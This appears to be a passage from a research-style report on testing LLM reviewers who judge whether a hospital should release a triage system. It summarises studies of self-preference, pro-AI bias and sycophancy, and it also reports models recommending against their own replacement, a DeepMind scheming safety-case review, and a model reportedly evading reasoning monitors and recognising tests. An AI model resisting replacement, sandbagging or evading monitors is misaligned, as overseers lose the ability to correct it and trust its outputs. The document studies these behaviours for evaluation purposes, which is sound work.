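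Asking reviewers to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates, meaning that predicted success rates were closest to actual ones. It also reduced confident mistakes. If the hospital had approved every patch given at least a 70% chance of success, it would have approved 72% of the failed patches using the standard reviewers' estimates and 45% using the bug-hunting reviewers'.

For GPT, however, looking for bugs lowered confidence in good and bad patches by almost the same amount. This raised the threshold for approval without making GPT better at telling good patches from bad ones, and a simple statistical correction to the original estimates calibrated them much better. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for bad patches than for good ones, which would be an improvement in telling them apart, but the sample was too small to be sure.

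In the main test, each model judged only its own patches, so these results don't show that the models favoured their own work. Kaddour and colleagues therefore had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks.

| Average predicted success | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT as judge | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini as judge | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, which looks like self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. Suppose both judges preferred GPT's patches by *g* points for reasons they shared, and each added *s* points for its own work. Then

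GPT's preference for GPT's patches = *g* + *s* = 23

Gemini's preference for GPT's patches = *g* − *s* = 19

so *g* is 21 and *s* is only 2. Most of GPT's apparent favouritism may therefore reflect the quality or appearance of its patches. GPT had also succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. The calculation assumes that both models favoured themselves equally, which 25 tasks can't confirm. Both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

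Poor discernment can also look like self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong will often miss the error in its answer, and might also miss a similar error in another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than it prefers a similarly wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

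Some self-preference seems to remain in fairer comparisons. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own outputs and equally familiar outputs from other models, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding test but only 1.03 on a medical one.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated code as more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. Telling the models that they had written the code had little effect, so a test that relies on such a label may miss the bias. If the hospital's model has helped draft the triage file, the review should therefore take place in a new conversation.

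### Proposals to use AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, ran three experiments on 11 models. They first asked the models for five recommendations in investment, study, careers and start-ups, with questions such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. They call this prominence, not bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists, and asking for the best options "right now" may encourage models to name AI.

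In the second experiment, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 American jobs. Half were AI jobs, and the other half had the same mix of occupations, states, industries, years and wage levels. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%.

Trabelsi and colleagues then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the estimates by 10.2%, while the recorded salaries of the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher than those of their matches. The title therefore influenced the models, but whether it influenced them too much depends on the recorded salaries. These were "prevailing wages", the standard rates for an occupation, area and level of seniority. If employers pay AI specialists more than the standard rate, some of the apparent overestimate was correct.

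In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes had awarded in a year. They overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than similar computing programmes. The gap fell to 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year. One possible reason is that the models didn't fully account for many AI programmes being too new to have produced graduates.

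None of the three experiments asked models to approve a proposal, but overestimating the benefits of AI could lead a model to approve one. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated company boards, whose decisions are closer to the hospital's. GPT-4o wrote short proposals, some to hand executive decisions to AI agents and others for ordinary changes such as combining suppliers. About half contained a fatal flaw. Boards of five GPT-4o members then voted on the proposals.

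Each board had a personality: one trusted AI, another was sceptical of it, a "neutral" board was comfortable using AI tools, and a "generalist" board was unfamiliar with AI and never mentioned it. Every proposal appeared twice, once labelled as written by an AI and once as written by a human. Where the approval rate differed between the labels, the table gives both rates, with the AI label first.

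| Board | Flawed, AI delegation | Flawed, ordinary operations | Sound, AI delegation | Sound, ordinary operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 100% | 72% | 100% | 95% |
| Neutral | 95% | 56% / 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Generalist | 53% / 58% | 44% / 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Sceptical of AI | 5% / 21% | 11% / 22% | 90% / 100% | 100% |

The neutral board approved almost every flawed proposal to delegate to AI and just over half of the flawed ordinary ones. But the two sets weren't equally flawed. The flaws in the AI proposals included invented laws and agents with no spending limit, while the flaws in the ordinary proposals included savings larger than a department's whole budget. An invented law may be harder to notice than an impossible saving. The boards also read an analysis by an AI adviser, and the adviser may have defended one kind of proposal more persuasively than the other.

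Comparing boards avoids part of this problem, because they all voted on the same proposals with the same analysis. The neutral board approved flawed AI proposals about 39 points more often than the generalist board did, but flawed ordinary ones only 11 points more often. The difficulty of spotting the flaws can't easily explain that difference. Instructing a board member to be comfortable with AI apparently made it much less strict about AI proposals in particular.

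Every board in the study had a personality, so the study can't show how GPT-4o votes by default. The generalist board favoured flawed AI proposals by only about 8 points, a small difference for a set of 37 flawed texts. The hospital should check its reviewer's instructions for lines such as "you help us modernise care with AI", which could have the same effect even though they state no view on the triage system.

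Naming an AI as the author did not help proposals. Approval stayed the same on the board that trusted AI, fell slightly on the neutral and generalist boards, and fell by 13.5 points for flawed proposals on the sceptical board. The type of proposal affected approval much more than the named author did.

Mao and colleagues also ran a swap test on seven models, using two versions of the same CV. All seven preferred the version in which the candidate used AI pragmatically to the one in which the candidate stressed human oversight. The pragmatic version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 16 to 81 percentage points. When the CVs came from different candidates, the margin was only 3 to 17 points. When two CVs are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide the winner, so a large margin in a swap test doesn't imply a large effect on real decisions.

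Models don't favour AI in every setting, either. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found that eight models, when asked directly, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. The results differed when the models saw examples of how an expert and an algorithm had performed and had to choose between them.

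### Keeping or replacing the model itself

A model may also have to judge whether a company should replace it. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models on 1,000 invented upgrade decisions. Each decision compared the benchmark scores of a current system with those of a candidate replacement that was up to 5 points better on average. The model made a recommendation twice from the same scores, once as the current system and once as the candidate.

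The published measure is the share of decisions on which a model backs itself in both roles. A model that answered at random would do this 25% of the time. The full results also include how often each model recommended keeping the current system in each role. The difference between those two rates would be zero for random answers.

| Model | Keeps current system, cast as that system | Keeps current system, cast as the candidate | Difference |
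|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.2% | 0.2% | 77.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 77.4% | 0.9% | 76.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.7% | 3.8% | 53.9 points |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.7% | 3.5% | 32.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 30.0% | −20.0 points |

Quality can't explain these differences, because the scores were the same in both roles. But the test doesn't show which recommendation was right, since a company could reasonably keep a system that is only 1 point worse if switching is expensive.

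Migliarini and colleagues therefore added a neutral role, in which the model compared the two systems as an outside evaluator. Qwen3-30B Instruct matched its neutral recommendation 87% of the time when cast as the candidate, but only 32% of the time when cast as the current system. Most of its inconsistency came from recommending against its own replacement. However, models in the neutral role also often recommended keeping the current system when the candidate was only slightly better.

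In another version, the current system was known to produce more malicious or insecure code, while the candidate was equally capable and safer. Keeping the current system is much harder to defend in this version, yet six models still chose themselves both as the current system and as the candidate in 31% to 78% of cases.

The models may have been playing an advocate as instructed, so these results don't show that they wanted to survive. Some instructions told the model to speak as the system described, and one question was whether the company should "fight to retain it". Telling Qwen3-30B Instruct to put the company's interests before its own lowered the rate at which it backed itself in both roles from 77% to 48%, and telling it to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32%. These drops are consistent with role-playing explaining at least part of the results. The questions were also worded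 differently for each role, so the role wasn't the only thing that changed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended itself in both roles only 3.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the study, but it wasn't purely impartial, since it recommended the other system in both roles in 24% of decisions. In a test with real model names and scores, it also accepted replacement by some models with weaker results. This resembles the overcorrection against the user in the earlier bets.

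The test with real names also suggested that models favour replacements from their own developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. Some of that preference could be sensible, because switching to a newer model from the same company may need fewer changes. The study can't separate such practical reasons from favouritism.

### When the system awaiting release is an AI

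If the triage software is an AI system, the reviewer could favour it for several reasons at once. The reviewer might overestimate what AI can do, prefer the style of a file that a language model wrote, or be the same model that runs inside the software. No study has measured these effects together, and their combined effect may not equal their sum.

Overestimating the benefits of AI might matter less than overestimating the chance of success. In the earlier example, where the harm was nine times the benefit, the limit on the probability of serious failure was 10%. If the reviewer overestimated the benefit by 28%, as the models did for AI degrees relative to other computing degrees, the limit would rise to 1.28/(1.28 + 9), or about 12.5%. This would change the verdict only on borderline files. Overestimating the chance of success by 34 to 55 percentage points, as the coding agents did after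 seeing their patches, could change the verdict on clearly bad ones.

The hospital should also avoid asking the model inside the software, "Should we release you?" That question makes the model the candidate, and four of the five models in the table almost always recommended adoption when they were the candidate. It would be better to ask, "Should the hospital release this system?", and safer to ask a model from a different developer. That model could still favour AI in general, so the hospital should also submit the same file with the AI system replaced by a non-AI one.

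Approving the two versions equally could be a mistake. Suppose the alternative to the AI software is a fixed scoring chart, and nobody has finished checking either one on children. A paediatrician can read the chart and see how it treats a feverish toddler, but can't do the same with software that learned its rankings from data. The missing check therefore matters more for the AI software, and a good reviewer should be stricter with it. Before the hospital treats a difference in approval as bias, it needs experts to judge how large the difference should be.

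## How would one test approval of a high-stakes system with incomplete safeguards?

Testing one influence at a time can mislead the hospital, because one fault in a reviewer can hide another. If a model approves everything, for example, the hospital can't tell from its approvals whether it also follows the manager's wishes. A fuller test would use files that experts have already judged, and would vary the evidence, the user's stance, the plan's owner, whether a user is present, and the direction of the question together.

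None of the experiments described so far does all of this with release decisions. Those that reverse the user's stance mostly use factual questions or everyday disputes, and those without a user mostly use completed tasks that someone can check. The test would have to combine parts that researchers have tried separately.

### How well models review safety arguments

In fields such as aviation and medical devices, engineers set out the argument for a system's safety in an assurance case. This is a tree of claims, each supported by narrower claims or by evidence such as test results. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published cases, including one for an infusion pump. The models wrote 960 reviews, each listing problems and scoring a case from 1 (correct) to 5 (totally flawed) on one of four criteria.

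The infusion pump's case has a gap much like the hospital's. It includes a claim that the design deals with the risk of overinfusion, but no evidence for that claim. One DeepSeek-R1 review identified the gap and included a request for test results. Gemini also identified it, but wrongly reported that a claim about underinfusion had no support, probably because the two claims had the same label. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims.

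The models' scores for individual cases agreed about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.75, which could make it seem that the models consistently rated the cases as mediocre.

Step-by-step instructions and a worked example improved the average rating of DeepSeek-R1's reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness from 2.92 to 1.95, on a scale where 1 is best. A single co-author gave all these ratings, without an answer key.

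The study didn't measure approval, because no model had to accept or reject a case, and every request was neutral. However, the models often criticised a case over cited documents that the researchers hadn't supplied. The hospital's test file should therefore include every report it mentions, or a model may hold the release only because a report is missing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experts more directly. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a confident and clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

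Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. Random guesses on 92 independent pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and these pairs aren't independent, because they reuse 50 proposals. All the other models in the study scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain their results.

The human figure also comes from people who had talked the proposals over, whereas each model worked alone. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

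Some of the models' errors came from giving a proposal too much credit for answering the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. A release file that neatly answers the hospital's request may get the same undeserved credit, so every test file should have the same format.

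A choice between two proposals can't show a model's threshold for approval, and judging research proposals is different from deciding whether to release a system. Still, neither study gives the hospital much reason to trust a model's verdict without testing it.

### Files that differ in one safeguard

The testers start with a triage file in which all five safeguards work. They then make five copies, each with a different safeguard unfinished. In the copy where the check on children is unfinished, for example, a progress report of the same length and format replaces the final report. Everything else stays the same. The hospital's actual file, with two unfinished safeguards, can be a seventh version.

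The testers do the same for other systems, such as a drug-dose calculator or a tool that allocates beds. They also vary the order in which the files describe the safeguards. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points.

The gaps will vary in seriousness. The hospital might manage for a week without a complete log of decisions, but a system that misjudges toddlers could put a very sick child at the back of the queue. The test needs this variation so that its files range from clearly ready to clearly unready, with plenty near the borderline.

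The complete version has to deserve approval. If experts would withhold approval from that version for some other reason, they would withhold it from the other five too, and the test couldn't show whether a model responds to the missing safeguard.

### What an expert verdict rests on

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) shows how much work a verdict can take: six reviewers spent about four person-months examining one argument. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini's test results showed it lacked at least one.

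The reviewers spent much of that time working out what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so they defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Both points matter because how strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad the harm could be, how many people are exposed to it and whether anyone could intervene.

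The reviewers then looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. One step was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They challenged this by citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases, a single bad change got past ordinary controls.

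The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. Both the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were accidents, so they don't prove that a saboteur could cause similar damage without stealth. But the CrowdStrike incident shows that ordinary oversight can fail on the scale DeepMind had ruled out.

The reviewers judged each claim by asking how much more likely the test results would be if it were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They didn't publish numerical estimates, because the likelihoods were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

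The hospital's experts need to make the same distinction. A triage system may rank recorded cases well and still be unsafe on a crowded night. To judge its safety, the experts need to know where the system will run, which patients it will rank, who can override it, what counts as a serious failure and how much harm a delay would do. Each expert should judge the file alone before any discussion, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. The expert then records a verdict, any acceptable conditions and a probability of serious failure.

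The testers should give the experts and the model the same neutral request. In the DeepMind review, the reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, which is a sensible way to counter a developer's optimism. In a test of approval, experts with that aim would withhold approval from more files, and any model that disagreed with them would look too lenient.

Reviewing forty systems at four person-months each would take more than 13 person-years. Matched files reduce the work, because the experts need to understand each system only once before judging the difference each gap makes. Most hospital software should also take less time to review than a frontier AI model.

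### Combining the controls

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Evidence | All five safeguards work, or one of the five is unfinished |
| User's stance | Wants to release, states no view, or wants to wait |
| Owner | "My plan", "a colleague's plan", or no named owner |
| Presence of a user | A manager asks, or an automated process sends the file |
| Question | "Should the hospital release the system?" or "Should the hospital hold the system back?" |

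The manager's reason for wanting to release or wait should again be something unrelated to safety, such as the date of a board meeting.

Some combinations can't exist, because an automated process has no wishes and no plan of its own. With a manager present, three stances, three kinds of owner and two questions give 18 prompts per file. Without a manager, the plan belongs either to a named employee or to nobody, so the two questions give four more prompts, for a total of 22. To measure the effect of a user's presence, the testers should compare the automated prompts only with those in which the manager states no view and doesn't own the plan.

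Every prompt offers the same three answers: approve, approve with conditions, or hold. The testers vary the order of the answers and start a new conversation each time. In a separate conversation, they ask the model for the probability of serious failure, defined as it was for the experts.

The model's stated probability of harm shows whether a wrong approval comes from misjudged evidence or from too lenient a limit, as in the first section. If the verdict changes with what the manager wants but the probability doesn't, the manager is influencing the decision without changing the stated risk.

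### Scoring approval with conditions

Conditional approval is a reasonable answer to many unfinished plans, and a model without that option may approve more bad ones, as Andrade and colleagues' judges did. But "conditional approval" can describe very different decisions about the same plan, such as a triage system whose accuracy on children nobody has finished checking.

| Condition in the model's reply | How to score it |
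|---|---|
| "Finish the check on children before release." | Hold |
| "Use the system only for adults until the check is finished." | Conditional approval that addresses the gap |
| "Finish the check on children within three months of release." | Approval |
| "Monitor performance closely after release." | Approval |

Requiring the check to be finished before release has the same effect as holding the system back. Restricting the system to adults allows a release and protects children from the gap, provided that nurses can keep children out of the system. The experts have to decide whether that is realistic. A three-month deadline covers the right safeguard but leaves children exposed in the meantime, and close monitoring might reveal the harm only after it has happened.

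These scoring rules can greatly change the result. Suppose a model reviews 100 files that nobody should approve as they stand. It approves 20, approves 50 with conditions and holds 30. Counting all the conditional approvals as approvals gives a false approval rate of 70%, and counting none of them gives 20%. If 15 of the 50 conditional approvals require the missing safeguard before release and 10 impose a restriction that the experts accept, the other 25 are effectively approvals, and the false approval rate is 45%.

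The people who score the conditions shouldn't know what the manager wanted. If an LLM judge does the scoring, the testers should compare a sample of its scores with human scores, because LLM judges often accept bad work.

The conditions a model attaches to its approval can also reveal partial deference to the user. It might tell an eager manager to finish the check within three months, and a worried one to finish it before release. Both replies count as "approve with conditions", so a tester who compared only the labels would miss the difference.

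### A model of the verdicts

The testers can summarise the results with a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability:

logit *P*(approve) = *a* + *b* × evidence + *g* × stance

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)]. *P*(approve) includes approvals whose conditions don't address the gap. Stance is +1 if the user favours release, 0 if nobody states a view and −1 if the user is opposed. Evidence is positive for files that justify approval, negative for files that don't and zero at the threshold between them.

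The experts' probabilities can supply the evidence scores. If *q* is the experts' probability of serious failure and the limit is 10%, the score is

evidence = ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*] − ln 9

A 10% chance of failure gives a score of 0, a 23% chance gives about −1 and a 4% chance gives about +1. These scores are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them, so the testers should check whether the conclusions hold when they use only the experts' verdicts.

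The coefficient *a* measures how readily the model approves a borderline file when nobody states a preference. At 0 it approves half of such files, and at positive values it approves more. The coefficient *b* measures how strongly its verdicts respond to the evidence, and *g* measures how strongly they respond to the user's stated preference.

Here are two invented reviewers judging files with an evidence score of −1.

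| Reviewer | *a* | *b* | *g* | Approves, user in favour | Approves, no view stated | Approves, user opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| Model K | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 62% | 27% | 8% |

When nobody states a view, Model J's logit is 1.5 − 1, or 0.5, which corresponds to an approval rate of 62%. An eager manager raises the logit to 1.0 and the approval rate to 73%. A manager who opposes release lowers the logit to 0, and Model J still approves half of the files.

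Model J's main fault is a low approval threshold. When the user states no view, its approval rate reaches 50% at an evidence score of −*a*/*b*, or −1.5. At that score, the chance of serious failure is about one in three, far above the 10% limit.

Model K's threshold is in the right place when nobody states a view, but the user's view shifts it much more. The model still approves 27% of these bad files without encouragement, because its verdicts respond only weakly to the evidence. If *b* were 3 instead of 1, that rate would fall below 5%.

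The testers need good files as well as bad ones, because they can't tell a low threshold from poor discernment if every file has the same evidence score. A model with *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0 and *g* = 0.5 ignores the evidence, but at a score of −1 it has the same approval rates as Model J (73%, 62% and 50%). At a score of +1, with no view stated, it would approve 62% of files, while Model J would approve 92%.

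Testers should report *g* as well as the stance effect in percentage points, because the stance effect varies with the file. Model J's stance effect is 23 points at an evidence score of −1 but about 1 point at +3, where the model approves nearly everything. For Models A and B in the first section, *g* would be about 0.14 and 2.2.

The testers should also try separate coefficients for support and opposition, because a single *g* is appropriate only if both shift the logit equally. The full analysis also needs terms for who owns the plan, whether a user is present and the direction of the question. It should allow these effects to depend on one another, since a manager's wishes might matter more when the plan is the manager's own.

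In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score. Once many models had reviewed the hospital's files, a small selection of files might likewise be enough to check a new model. The testers would have to make sure the selection still covered every safeguard.

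### Results that would refute each diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model agrees with the user | *g* is close to zero, even on files that it sometimes approves and sometimes holds |
| Its threshold is too low | With no view stated, it approves no more than half of borderline files |
| Its discernment is poor | Approval falls steeply between files just above the borderline and files just below it |
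| It favours the user's own plans | It approves "my plan" no more often than a colleague's plan or one with no named owner |
| It favours whatever the question proposes | It approves equally often whether the question proposes release or holding back |

A model can have more than one of these faults, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the others. Model J, for example, has a low threshold and also follows the user a little.

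A *g* near zero means little if the model didn't detect what the manager wanted. After the verdict, the testers can ask the model in the same conversation which outcome the manager would prefer. If it usually answers correctly, it could identify the manager's preference and still gave the same verdict.

The testers should also decide in advance what size of effect is too small to matter. A difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because they used too few files. The hospital might decide, for example, that a stance effect of under 5 percentage points wouldn't justify removing managers' remarks from its files.

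### How many files the test needs

The number of bad files needed depends on the question. If the files were independent, about 66 under each stance would give the testers an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Model J's 73% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the smaller difference between 73% and 62% would take nearly 300 per stance. Ruling out a stance effect larger than 5 points would take more than 700 if the true effect were zero and approval were around 62%. Sending the same files under every stance should reduce these numbers, because differences between files then largely cancel out.

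Residual approval is harder to estimate, because files about the same system resemble each other. About 91 independent files would be enough to estimate a rate of 62% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence. With *m* files per system and a correlation of *ρ* between their verdicts, the testers need to multiply that number by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

If each system supplies five bad files and the correlation is 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2. The test then needs about 200 bad files from 40 systems. A pilot study would show whether 0.3 is realistic. The testers will need more systems if the experts approve some of the files that have an unfinished safeguard.

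Forty systems with six files each make 240 files. With 22 prompts per file and five replies per prompt, each model gives 26,400 verdicts as well as its separate probability estimates. A program can collect these, so the experts' time is likely to be the main constraint. Repeated replies make the estimated approval rate for each file more precise, but they can't replace a wider range of systems.

A hospital that only wants to know whether managers influence its reviewer could use a much smaller test. Fourteen systems would supply 70 files with an unfinished safeguard, and the comparison between managers doesn't need expert verdicts.

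### When experts disagree

Expert verdicts may be less reliable than they look. In the TASTE project, researchers discussed two proposals in pairs. A researcher's preference between the proposals matched those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time before the discussion and 49% after it, so discussion alone didn't improve this agreement.

Agreement improved only on preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, rising from 59% to 68%. That rise could easily be chance, since there were only about 70 comparisons at each stage. Agreement reached 83% when Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, but fewer than 20 comparisons qualified.

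Talking can resolve some disagreements but not others. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal. In another 23%, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. The hospital's experts might similarly agree on what the file contains but disagree about how often the network will fail.

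The testers would do better to keep the files on which the experts don't confidently agree and report those results separately. Dropping them would remove many borderline cases, where a manager's wishes are most likely to change the verdict. No single verdict on these files counts as correct, but the testers can still measure whether the manager's stance changes the model's answer.

Random errors in the experts' scores make the estimate of *b* too small, so a model may seem less discerning than it is. A consistent bias shifts the estimate of *a* instead. If the experts are too strict and score every file one unit too low, a reviewer with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 will appear to have *a* = 1, and the testers will wrongly conclude that its approval threshold is too low. The estimate of *g* won't change, because managers on both sides send the same files.

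### When the model recognises the test

A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. If it is stricter with all the files, the testers will underestimate *a*. If it recognises the manager's remark as a test of sycophancy, they will underestimate *g*.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. The testers should still search that reasoning for mentions of a test, but finding none wouldn't prove that the model hadn't recognised it.

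Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that item-by-item analysis can detect simple forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This analysis may be less useful here, because a model that became equally cautious about every file would look the same as one that really had a higher threshold for approval.

Realistic test files should help. The testers can base them on old release decisions, avoid stock phrases such as "Person A", and send them through the software the hospital uses for ordinary reviews, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on the verdicts. They can then have experts judge a sample of the model's real reviews. If the model approves unready systems much more often in real reviews than in test files with similar evidence scores, the hospital should rely on the rate from real reviews.
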